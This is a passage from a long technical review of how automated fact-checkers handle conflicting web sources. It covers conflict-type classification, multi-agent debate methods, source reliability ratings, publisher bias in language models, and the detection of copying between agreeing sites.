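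The retest also covered 11 "decision models", which choose among fixed options without writing any text. They scored 50–67%, and the paid ones cost $0.04–0.41 per thousand questions, against $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Khatri and colleagues tried splitting the choice of type into yes-or-no questions, including whether all the answers could be correct at the same time, which is essentially the compatibility test. Accuracy fell for all 11 models. One of them, Jev 1.13, which the team examined more closely, tended to treat opposing opinions as compatible and labelled 89 of 102 opinion questions as complementary. Giving the model all five definitions and asking it to choose one worked better.

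The team removed all the publication dates and, in a separate test, added a ranking of the pages by age. Neither change measurably affected accuracy for Gemini 3.8 Flash or any decision model, although the team had expected dates to help the models recognise outdated pages. The models seem to rely on the text itself, including phrases such as "former" and "as of". This result applies only to recognising that pages differ because of time, and a checker still needs a date from somewhere to choose the latest marriage count.

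CONFLICTS has few cases of misinformation, so Khatri and colleagues made 96 more by taking questions on which the sources agreed and changing the answer on one page to a plausible wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets of sources as misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the originals. It labelled about 28% of the altered sets as having no conflict and the remaining 20% as one of the other types. Choosing the wrong type can do harm because if the model labels the false answer as complementary, then under the rules above, it should present that answer as a second correct one.

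The benefit of predicted types in the retest depended on who was judging. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the answers, and two models judged them separately:

| What the writing model was told | Proper answers, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proper answers, judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No type | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Type predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| Correct type | 95.3% | 96.8% |

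The correct type helped under both judges. The predicted type helped a little under Gemini 2.5 Flash but made no significant difference under Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a check on 100 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human annotators 92% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 87%, which slightly favours Gemini 2.5 Flash's result. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was also judging its own answers, and neither judge saw the search results.

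All these gains are far smaller than the original 24 points, mainly because the starting score is much higher. With the same instruction and without being told the type, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.7% in the original study and 87.9% in the retest. It was also the judge both times, but with different judging instructions, and more lenient judging probably explains most of the rise. On conflicting opinions, the model scored 82.4% in the retest without being told the type, so the original 36.2% probably reflects strict judging as well as a weakness in the model. These last two figures aren't fully comparable, because the original one came from the version with extra reasoning.

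Predicting the conflict type takes little compute and may improve how a checker reports disagreements. But the prediction misses nearly half of the planted errors, so it isn't reliable enough to be the only basis for ignoring a page.

### Resolving conflicts by debate

Several types of conflict can occur at once. Suppose the question is when Michael Jordan was born. Some pages give 1963 for the basketball player, one gives 1956 for the professor Michael I. Jordan, and another gives 1998 for the basketball player, which is false. The right answer keeps 1963 and 1956 and drops 1998. A majority vote would leave out the professor's birth year, and so would a rule that picks the single best page.

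Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, designed a method called MADAM-RAG for such cases. It works as follows:

1. Each retrieved document goes to a separate agent, a copy of the same language model, which answers the question from that document alone.
2. An aggregator, also a language model, compares the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
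3. Each agent sees the combined answer and the explanation, looks at its own document again, and keeps or changes its answer.
4. The aggregator and agents repeat this for up to three rounds in total, stopping early if no agent changes its answer. The aggregator's last answer is the final one.

In the Jordan example, the explanation shows that 1963 and 1956 belong to different people, so those two agents keep their answers. The agent with 1998 cannot support its date against the other page on the basketball player, and the aggregator drops it. The professor's year stays in the answer because a separate agent handled his page. In a single long prompt, the model might have overlooked that page among several about the more famous Jordan.

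To test the method, the team built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions about names that more than one person or thing shares. Each question has one to three valid answers, and one to three documents support each valid answer. The team then added up to two documents with the correct answer replaced by a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. On average, a question comes with 5.53 documents, 3.84 of which support a valid answer. A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and none of the wrong ones.

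The team also used FaithEval, where the documents conflict but only one answer is correct. The table compares MADAM-RAG with putting all the documents into one prompt:

| Model | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

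The gains are large on FaithEval but only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs, where about two thirds of responses still fail even with the best model. Performance also fell as the team added more false documents, though MADAM-RAG still scored higher than a single prompt given the same number of false documents. All three models are old, so the absolute scores matter less than the comparison.

Much of the benefit seems to come before the agents debate. With Llama on FaithEval, accuracy reached 37.8% after the first round, in which each agent read only its own document and the aggregator combined the answers. Later rounds added 5.3 points. Reading the documents separately and then comparing the answers therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over a single prompt.

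Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, found something similar with smaller models. They had each model answer from randomly chosen documents one at a time and took the most common answer, without debate or document scoring. On questions with deliberately contradictory documents, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 13.9% to 50.6%, as much as a version in which three agents also scored every document. Mistral 7B gained much more when agents also scored the documents. Qwen3 8B, which already coped well with a single prompt, gained nothing from reading the documents separately. A checker that runs on a strong model may therefore not need to read documents separately or score them.

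A 2026 method takes a different approach and classifies the conflict before resolving it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, compare the retrieved documents in pairs, which makes ten pairs for five documents. A small classifier looks at the embeddings of each pair and decides whether the two conflict. If its confidence is below 0.7, it passes the pair to a language model. That happens for about a quarter of pairs. The system then treats each conflict according to its type:

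- For a factual conflict, it scores the sources on qualities such as authority and recency and prefers the highest.
- For a conflict over time, it prefers the latest source and mentions the change.
- For a conflict of opinion, it presents all the views with their sources.

The classifier uses the same small embedding model in which Ye and colleagues found paraphrases and contradictions mixed together. After training on 2,400 labelled pairs, it still detected conflicts with 89.2% accuracy. Sending the uncertain pairs to a language model raised accuracy to 90.8%, and sending every pair raised it to 95.1% at nearly three times the cost.

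ConflictRAG's answers were correct 5.3 to 6.1 points more often than those of the best competing method, which uses a single prompt to have the model find, classify and resolve conflicts. Part of that gap may come from the judge's bias toward neatly structured answers. The team estimates that at least 3.1 points would remain without that bias.

When the ConflictRAG team removed the classification step and treated every conflict as factual, correctness fell by 7.9 points. In the experiments by Cattan and colleagues, knowing the type of conflict improved how answers were presented but not their correctness. Here it seems to have improved correctness too. However, the team measured the drop on questions into which it had inserted conflicts of these same types, using GPT-4o to help, so the test suited the method. Like the models tested on CONFLICTS, ConflictRAG had trouble with opinions, and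 it identified the type correctly 74.3% of the time overall.

Wang, Li and colleagues didn't test ConflictRAG on RAMDocs or against MADAM-RAG, so the scores don't show which system is better, but the designs suit different problems. ConflictRAG has no category for compatible answers, so it could classify answers about the two Michael Jordans as a factual conflict and discard one. MADAM-RAG can keep both, but it has no rule for preferring newer pages. It also needs more computation, with up to 18 language model calls for five documents and three rounds, whereas ConflictRAG compares most pairs without a language model.

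ConflictRAG's approach looks like the better fit for checking a single claim. A well-written criterion already specifies which Michael Jordan the claim is about, so MADAM-RAG's main advantage no longer applies. The remaining conflicts come mostly from outdated pages, errors and differences of opinion.

Debate also seems to work less well outside the original tests. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts it to a set of Chinese and English documents based on RAMDocs. It did better than a single prompt on documents written from templates, but worse once the researchers made the wording more natural. A few fixed rules could extract every answer from the template version, so success there required little understanding of the text.

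Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and ran it on 921 factual questions without any planted errors. It answered 56.6% correctly and gave no answer to 41.4%, while an ordinary single prompt answered about 92% correctly. The rebuild may partly explain this result, because its agents saw one another's full answers between rounds, while the original paper describes giving them the aggregator's summary. Still, the original team tested MADAM-RAG only on datasets built around conflict or ambiguity. A checker will often retrieve pages that agree, so a method that helps with disputes isn't much use if it also stops the checker from confirming simple facts.

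## How reliable a source is

When two pages contradict each other, the checker has to decide which is more likely to be right. To do so, it needs each source's reliability, meaning how often the source is right on a given kind of question. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) defines reliability as the probability that a source gives the correct value for a fact, assuming it gives one. A site with ten facts, all correct, therefore has a reliability of 1, while a site with a million facts and 200,000 errors has a reliability of 0.8.

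### Authority, popularity, search rank and relevance

Checkers rarely have that number, so they use substitutes that are easier to observe. All of them can come apart from reliability.

Authority is a source's recognised standing. A state news agency has authority because it speaks for a government, but that doesn't make it reliable on that government's conduct. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) describes a popular chatbot that denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news.

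Google's PageRank score mostly measures popularity, because Google calculates it from the links between pages. Dong and colleagues looked at 15 gossip sites and found that 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Accurate sites can also be obscure. The team inspected 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

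A high search rank doesn't guarantee that a source is reliable. Schlichtkrull turned ten false claims from AVeriTeC into questions and entered them into Google. The first page of results included the original source of the false claim for six of them, and a different page supporting the claim for the other four.

Search systems are good at measuring relevance, which makes it easy to confuse with reliability. A Yahoo Answers page that gives New Zealand as Catherine Zeta-Jones's home country is relevant to a question about where she comes from, but she was born in Wales. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran six standard retrieval methods on pairs of news articles. Removing or swapping the publishers' names made little difference to which article ranked higher, so a retrieval score contains almost no information about the publisher.

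### Reliable on what?

A company's own website is good evidence of its address, because the staff know where they work and a wrong address would lose them customers. The same website is poor evidence of how good the company's product is, because the staff have a reason to exaggerate. A recall notice on the website is strong evidence of a problem with the product, because nobody at the company wanted to publish it. A single reliability score for the website would be wrong for at least one of these claims.

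For each criterion, a checker should ask whether the source could know the answer and whether it gains from giving a particular one. Paul Pogba knew whether he had retired from international football, but he would be a less useful source on whether he was France's best midfielder.

A source's credibility can depend on the subject. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, give the example of Drugs.com, which is more credible on drugs than on films. They note that nobody has large-scale data on reliability by both source and kind of claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) treats the failure to distinguish between kinds of claim as a central limitation of ratings that give each source one score. In practice, a checker usually has a general rating for a site and has to adjust it to the criterion being checked.

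### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have a simple way to avoid confusing a source's record with the truth of a particular report. They give each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The best-known version, often called the Admiralty code after British naval intelligence, looks like this:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
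| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtful |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

Mehr's story about Pogba might have started as E6, with an E because Media Bias/Fact Check flags Mehr as untrustworthy and a 6 because there was nothing yet to compare the story with. After Pogba denied it, the grade would have been E5. If he had confirmed it, the grade would have been E1, with Mehr's E unchanged. The scheme only works if graders don't automatically give good sources good numbers.

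The last row, F, is useful for web pages. An unknown blog is an F because nobody has assessed its record. A checker that gives every unrated site a low score is treating those sites as if they were rated E.

Researchers who study how models treat sources make the same separation. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented pairs of conflicting facts that were equally plausible, so that any change in a model's answer had to come from the source label. (The models generally favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals.)

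### Ratings by people

Media Bias/Fact Check, which is run by volunteers, rates the factual reporting of websites on a scale from "very high" to "very low". NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists, scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria. Some concern accuracy, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, and others concern transparency, such as whether it discloses its owner. A site can therefore lose points without having published an error.

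The different rating systems broadly agree. Ashkinaze and colleagues use a score that Hause Lin and colleagues built in 2023 by combining several sets of ratings, and they take the agreement between the sets as a sign that they all measure something real. They are probably right, although raters who use similar criteria and read the same fact-checks would also tend to agree.

Coverage is a bigger problem. Vykopal and colleagues had Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for about 8,000 domains, a tiny part of the web. Schlichtkrull collected 40 sources from the first page of Google results for 20 disputed questions. Media Bias/Fact Check had reports on 29 of them, but 9 of those reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information, so only half of the sources were fully covered. Yet these sources were easy to find and mostly about controversial topics, which the site should cover best.

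Vykopal and colleagues classified some unrated sites by category, counting government and research sites as credible and social media as mixed, and left the rest out of their credibility scores. This is a sensible way to get through thousands of citations, but it judges government and research sites by their authority rather than their record of accuracy.

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of sources they have discussed repeatedly, sorted into groups such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should normally not use a deprecated source at all. *The Sun*, which helped spread the Pogba story, is deprecated. Unusually, the list sometimes rates parts of a publisher separately. Editors treat articles by *Forbes* staff as generally reliable but those by outside contributors as generally unreliable, and they trust *Rolling Stone* more on music than on politics.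 A checker that looks up only the domain name would miss these distinctions. The list has only several hundred entries and reflects editors' judgement about what belongs in an encyclopedia, so a source's absence from it means very little.

### Ratings by language models

A language model can rate any site in seconds, which would solve the coverage problem if the ratings were good. Yang and Menczer (2025) asked models to score the credibility of news outlets, presenting each outlet on its own and without context. Ashkinaze and colleagues report that models in such studies reproduce human judgements moderately well. In their own experiment, agreement was also moderate, with a correlation of 0.41 between the models' ratings of 132 news sites and the combined expert score, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

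It's also unclear what the models base their ratings on. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check and found that the models associate credibility with particular words and phrases. An unreliable site can imitate such wording more easily than it can build a record of accuracy.

Schlichtkrull proposes writing a short background check on the publisher instead of giving it a score. The check covers the site's background, including its owner, funding, purpose, known biases and failed fact-checks. His system runs seven fixed searches on each publisher, extracts answers from the results and has a language model add them to the text one at a time. The check on the site Natural News, for example, includes its owner, its income from health supplements and its history of false claims about vaccines. A reader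 can use these details to judge the site differently on vaccines than on the date of a trade fair, which a single score doesn't allow.

The automatic checks left out most of what the human-written ones contained. GPT-3.5 recovered 26.1% of the facts in Media Bias/Fact Check's reports with web search and 22.7% without it. With search, it contradicted 6.3% of the facts. The scoring was noisy, and even a human-written report compared with itself recovered only 84.1%. The missing facts were most often names, such as the editor's, but they also included failed fact-checks. GPT-3.5 is very old, and a current model would presumably do much better.

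Even these incomplete checks helped. Eleven researchers answered questions from pairs of conflicting pages and rated how hard it was to decide which page to trust. With a background check, the average difficulty rating fell from 2.88 to 1.95 on a five-point scale. They also compared answers that GPT-4 wrote from one of the pages, with and without a check. They preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without it in 26.

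A background check is drawn from web pages, which may be unreliable. Checking those pages would require more pages, without end. Schlichtkrull accepts this and concludes that a background check can establish trust only for a reader who already trusts some sources. The same is true of expert ratings, since whoever uses them has to trust the experts.

### Counting correct facts

Dong and colleagues, who worked at Google, tried to measure reliability directly from the facts on each site. Nobody has a list of all the right answers to compare them with, so the team relied on a circular idea: a fact is probably true if accurate sites state it, and a site is probably accurate if its facts are true. In outline, the method works like this:

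1. Software extracts simple facts from web pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".
2. Every site starts with the same accuracy, for example 0.8.
3. For each fact, the method calculates how probable each competing value is, given which sites state it.
4. Each site's accuracy becomes the average probability of the facts on it.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the method assumes that a site with accuracy *A* states the true value with probability *A*, and each of *n* possible false values with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. When a site states a value, this multiplies the odds that the value is true by *nA*/(1 − *A*). The team set *n* to 10, so a site with an accuracy of 0.95 multiplies the odds by 190, and a site with an accuracy of 0.6 by 15.

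If two of the better sites give one birthplace for an actor and three of the worse sites give another, the odds are 190² to 15³, or about 11 to 1, in favour of the first, although a majority vote would choose the second. But multiplying the odds is only valid if the sites are independent. Dong and colleagues knew that some sites copy from others, but had no way to detect copying across billions of pages.

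Errors came from the extraction software far more often than from the pages. In the paper's worked example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. Five extraction programs of varying quality read the pages and produce 12 results for each country. The full model therefore estimates the quality of each program as well as the accuracy of each site, so that a program's misreading doesn't lower the accuracy estimate of a good site.

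The team extracted 2.8 billion facts from more than 2 billion pages. They could score 119 million pages (under 6%) and 5.6 million websites (about a fifth), far more than any expert rating covers. Most pages had too few extracted facts to score, and the method can't assess arguments, opinions or anything else that doesn't reduce to a simple fact.

A high score could also be undeserved. Of the 100 high-scoring sites the team inspected, 12 failed mainly because their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films, for instance, could score well by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi. Two more sites scored well on facts unrelated to their main topic. The most accurate versions of the method also took their starting values from Freebase, a database of facts that Google owned, so errors in Freebase could affect the scores.

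### Which sources models favour

A language model that reads search results tends to favour some sources even when nobody gives it ratings. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of items with the same meaning but different publishers, and the models consistently chose some publishers over others. The preferences were similar across models and stronger in larger ones.

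Some of this behaviour is sensible. When the researchers attributed papers to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the models chose it 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. The models therefore take some account of which subjects a source is reliable on, which most reliability ratings do not. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because they cover many subjects.

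Other preferences are harder to justify. Some models favoured news sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. Models also treated a source differently depending on whether it was described as "established in" a given year or as the equivalent number of years old. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its X handle, so it may not have recognised that both referred to the same organisation. A model that relies on how a name looks could also mistake an impostor with a similar name for the real source.

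Dai and colleagues studied what this means for citations. They collected 1,340 pairs of articles from 2024, one from a left-leaning and one from a right-leaning American outlet, both on the same event. Five models answered a question about each event and cited the articles. The researchers then calculated a citation preference index:

(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

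The index ranged from 5% to 10.6%. At 10.6%, Qwen2.5 14B was the most one-sided model, giving about 55 of every 100 citations to the left-leaning article and 45 to the right-leaning one. The bias was consistent but not huge. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), a small test on 12 statements, found a similar leaning in ChatGPT and Claude, which favoured the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN.

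The names of the outlets caused most of the bias. When Dai and colleagues removed them, the index fell sharply, and when they swapped the names between the two articles, it nearly reversed. The models identified an article's leaning with 54–64% accuracy from its text, where guessing would give 50%, and with 81–99.8% accuracy from the outlet's name alone. Khan and colleagues got a similar result with articles on 3,855 news events, where right-leaning articles did better when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

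How far this is a fault is debatable. A careful human reader also considers who published an article, and if the favoured outlets make fewer errors, favouring them will improve answers on average. Dai and colleagues advise against hiding outlet names, because the model would lose a useful signal of credibility. But political leaning is not a measure of reliability, and neither experiment measured whether the favoured articles were more accurate. Telling the models to avoid bias changed little in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, and mostly made the leaning stronger in those by Dai and colleagues.

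The models in both papers are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search for products, hotels and research papers. It compared pairs of items in which the better one met every requirement the worse one did, plus one more. When the worse item came from a source the model favoured and the better one from a source it disfavoured, the worse item won 68% of the time. It won 2% of the time when the sources were swapped, and 19% when both sources were neutral.

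The same team showed how training can create such a preference. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. One shop in each pair had the better product in 80% of the training examples. After training, the models chose that shop 70–75% of the time even when the products were equally good. In effect, the models had learned a reliability rating for each shop and kept using it when they could have compared the products.

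The preference also weakened when the researchers added the missing price to both products. Choosing a product is different from judging a claim, but a checker could likewise look for missing evidence before relying on a publisher's name.

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked again. The correlation between how much the models changed their answers and how reliable the site was came to only 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the site's popularity. Larger and newer models did no better on reliability, but the test included no model newer than GPT-5.

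These correlations probably understate how well models can use sources. The researchers made up the figures, many of which were two or three times too high or too low, and a model that recognises an absurd number should ignore it whoever published it. Still, when the models had to rate each site first, their changes of answer correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they had information about the sources that they did not normally use.

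### Objections to ranking by authority

Institutions are sometimes wrong even within their own expertise. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated that Covid-19 was not airborne, and it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A checker that always ranked the WHO first would have marked correct claims about airborne spread as false. The WHO is still right more often than the alternatives on most health questions, which is a reason to give its pages more weight but not to treat them as the final word. Under the two-part scheme, the WHO could keep its B while this statement received a worse number.

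Ratings also work best for English-language news, especially American news. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the political ratings they used reflect an American view. Vykopal and colleagues found that 77–92% of citations for health claims were to credible sites, compared with only 66–79% for local claims. The local sources may have been worse, but raters may also know less about them. A checker can reduce the problem by treating unrated sites as unknown and researching them, as Schlichtkrull's system does. That takes more time, and there may be little to find about a small local site.

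Witnesses often have no recognized authority. The first person to report a flood or a police shooting may be a resident with a phone, and the official account may come hours later from people who weren't there or who have something to hide. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tested how eight models choose between types of source. Seven ranked government and regulatory sources first, and all eight ranked anonymous crowdsourced information last. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked people directly affected by the matter first, choosing them in 85% of comparisons.

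Anonymous posts rank low for good reason, since anyone can pretend to have been there. But if a resident posts a photograph of a recognisable street under water, the checker can test it. The resident may also be more reliable than the city's website on whether the street is flooded, because staff might not update the site until morning.

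## Whether agreeing sources are independent

A checker that knows how reliable each source is must still work out how much evidence their agreement provides. Seven named outlets reported that Paul Pogba had quit the French team. Suppose each was right about such stories 60% of the time and had reported this one independently. Starting from even odds, their agreement would raise the odds that the story was true to about 17 to 1. If all seven were repeating one sports website, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, the same as for that website alone.

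Two sources are independent if neither copied the other and they do not share an origin. The Admiralty code's top grade for information, "confirmed by other sources", means little unless those sources are independent. Agreement between sources that are not independent was a problem long before AI answers. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and the supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines as examples of false news that spread from source to source.

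### What agreement is worth

A source with accuracy *A* judges a true-or-false claim correctly with probability *A*. It therefore confirms a true claim with probability *A* and a false one with probability 1 − *A*, so its confirmation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *A*/(1 − *A*). This factor is 9 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 1.5 for an accuracy of 0.6. For an accuracy of 0.5 it is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

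When sources are independent, their factors multiply. Suppose one source with an accuracy of 0.9 gives one answer, three with an accuracy of 0.6 give the other, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. The strong source contributes a factor of 9, and the weak ones together contribute 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375. The odds are 9 to 3.375 in favour of the strong source, so it has about a 73% chance of being right. Six independent weak sources would be needed to outweigh it.

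If the three weak sources are copies of one page, together they contribute 1.5. The odds become 9 to 1.5, so the strong source has about an 86% chance of being right. More copies of that page would not change this.

Many criteria have more than two possible answers. For example, a page could give any of dozens of wrong years for a company's founding. If there are *n* equally likely wrong answers, the factor becomes *nA*/(1 − *A*), as in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. With ten wrong answers, the strong source has a factor of 90 and each weak source has a factor of 15. Three independent weak sources then have a combined factor of 15³ = 3,375 and outweigh the strong source by 37.5 to 1.

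The result reverses because sources are less likely to agree on a wrong answer by chance when there are more wrong answers. If only two answers are possible, three independent sources that are each right 60% of the time will all be wrong, and therefore agree, 6.4% of the time. With ten equally likely wrong answers, they all give the same wrong one only 0.064% of the time. They are still all right 21.6% of the time, so their agreement is much better evidence that the answer is correct.

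| | Three independent weak sources | Three copies of one weak source |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers | Strong source favoured, 2.7 to 1 | Strong source favoured, 6 to 1 |
| One right answer and ten wrong ones | Weak sources favoured, 37.5 to 1 | Strong source favoured, 6 to 1 |

Mistaking copies for independent sources does more harm when there are more ways to be wrong. In the bottom row, this mistake exaggerates the case for the weak sources by a factor of 225.

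Many sources are only partly independent. A reporter may start from a news agency's story and then phone the club. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula in which *k* sources whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* count as *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources count as 1.5 independent ones, ten count as about 1.8, and no number of sources counts as more than 2. The formula assumes numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, such as several guesses at the size of a crowd, so it is only a rough guide for true-or-false claims. It does show that treating partly dependent sources as one can also be a mistake, because that discards whatever the reporter learned from the club.

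### Shared misconceptions

The factor of 15 for a weak source depends on wrong answers being spread evenly, and often they are not. Writers who have never read each other's work could all say that Artemis II orbits the Moon, because most people would expect a Moon mission to do so.

Suppose 80% of the wrong answers to a question are the same popular mistake, and the three weak sources all give that answer. If it is wrong, each source still had a 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 probability of giving it, compared with 0.04 when errors are spread over ten answers. The factor for each source drops from 15 to 0.6/0.32, or about 1.9, and the three factors multiply to only 6.6. The strong source keeps its factor of 90, assuming that errors would be spread evenly if the popular answer were true. The odds now favor the strong source's answer by about 14 to 1, whereas before they favored the weak sources' answer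 by 37.5 to 1.

None of these sources copied another, so they are independent in the usual sense, but their errors are still correlated. A checker should therefore rule out copying and also ask whether people who were guessing would tend to give the sources' answer.

Language models share misconceptions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Such agreement was substantially higher among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Three AI-written pages that agree may therefore be much weaker evidence than three independent pages that agree, and the same applies to three models that a checker uses as judges.

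A popular mistake can also affect the model that reads the pages. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an outside source's errors more often when they already find those errors plausible. A test that plants random wrong answers could therefore make a checker look safer than it is.

### Estimating accuracy and truth together

These calculations need each source's accuracy, which a checker rarely has. Truth discovery methods, such as *Knowledge-Based Trust*, estimate the sources' accuracy and the true answers together, using only what the sources state. *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (Yin, Han and Yu, 2008) describes TruthFinder, an earlier method designed for websites. It uses a similar loop, which scores each value by the trustworthiness of the sites that state it, then each site by the average score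 of its values, and repeats until the scores settle. Similar values also raise one another's scores, because a site that gives a researcher's university as "UW", for example, may mean "UWisc".

TruthFinder's basic score for a value is the probability that at least one of the sites stating it is right. For three sites with a trustworthiness of 0.6, this is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. If a site with a trustworthiness of 0.9 states a different value, that value gets 90%. Only one of the values can be true, so the two scores can't both be right. The calculation leaves out the sites that disagree, whereas multiplying the odds includes them. TruthFinder reduces its overconfidence with a "dampening factor" of 0.3, partly to allow for copying, but it applies the same factor to copied and independent values.

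Copying can do more damage when sources are repeatedly reweighted by their estimated accuracy than in a simple vote. If one bad page has many copies, its values win the first round, so the copies look accurate and get more weight in the second. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), simulated a set of sources in which 80% were copiers. Methods that estimated accuracy but didn't detect copying, including TruthFinder, did worse than a plain majority vote.

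### Detecting copying from shared errors

Two pupils who hand in the same correct answers have probably both studied. If they also share an odd mistake, the teacher will suspect copying. Dong and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They assume that independent sites have some error rate, that a copier copies most of its values, and that wrong values are spread evenly. With an error rate of 20%, a copying rate of 80% and ten possible wrong values, each fact that both sites state changes the odds of copying as follows:

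| What the two sites state | Effect on the odds that one copied the other |
|---|---|
| The same true value | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false value | Multiplied by 40 |
| Different values | Divided by 5 |

Suppose that, before any comparison, the probability that one of two sites copied the other is 20%. If the sites agree on five claims and all five are true, the probability rises to 38%. If one of the five is false, it rises to 95%.

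Shared misconceptions also affect this calculation. If the false value is a popular mistake that accounts for 80% of all errors, the factor falls from 40 to about 5. The researchers describe an extension for cases where some errors are more common than others, and give outdated values as an example of a common error.

To use the table, the method has to know which values are false, and to find the false values it has to know who copied. It therefore alternates between the two. The paper illustrates this with five sites that list the employers of five computer scientists:

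| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

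Only Site 1 is right about everyone. Sites 4 and 5 copied Site 3, so a majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Site 5 also introduced an error of its own.

In the first round, before the method has identified which shared values are false, it gives an 87% probability of copying between Sites 1 and 2, which agree on three people, and 99% among Sites 3, 4 and 5. It then counts the votes again with less weight on suspected copies, which corrects the employers for DeWitt and Halevy. Sites 1 and 2 now turn out to share only true values, so the probability that one copied the other drops to 18%. Sites 3, 4 and 5 share false values, so they are still suspected of copying. Carey's employer is harder to determine because three sites or groups of sites each give a different one. The method finds the correct one once it also estimates accuracy and gives Site 1 more weight.

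A suspected copier keeps part of its vote because it may have checked some facts itself. If there is a 40% probability that a site copied another, and copiers copy 80% of their values, the site's vote counts as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. A third site that is equally likely to have copied each of the other two gets 0.68², or 0.46. The three agreeing sites then have 2.14 votes instead of 3.

The team also tested the method on real listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They compared the results with the covers of 100 books:

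| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Accuracy only | 79% |
| Copying only | 83% |
| TruthFinder | 83% |
| Accuracy and copying | 87% |
| Accuracy, copying and similar values | 89% |

With 100 books, a gap of 2 or 4 points could be due to chance, but the improvement over a majority vote is large. The most copied shops were not especially accurate. A vote among only the ten most copied shops got 58% of the author lists right, fewer than a vote among all the shops.

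Deliberate deception is harder to catch. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sites, 1,000 sites that copied everything from one source could not get a single false value accepted. But four sites were enough if they were accurate about everything else and copied only 80% of their values. Getting five false values accepted this way took more than 700 sites.

Looking for shared errors to detect copying suits large databases in which the same sites list many of the same things. A checker investigating one claim may have ten pages from ten sites with only one relevant fact on each, so there is no pattern of shared errors to find. It then has to look for copied text or trace where the pages got their information.

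### Tracing pages to their origin

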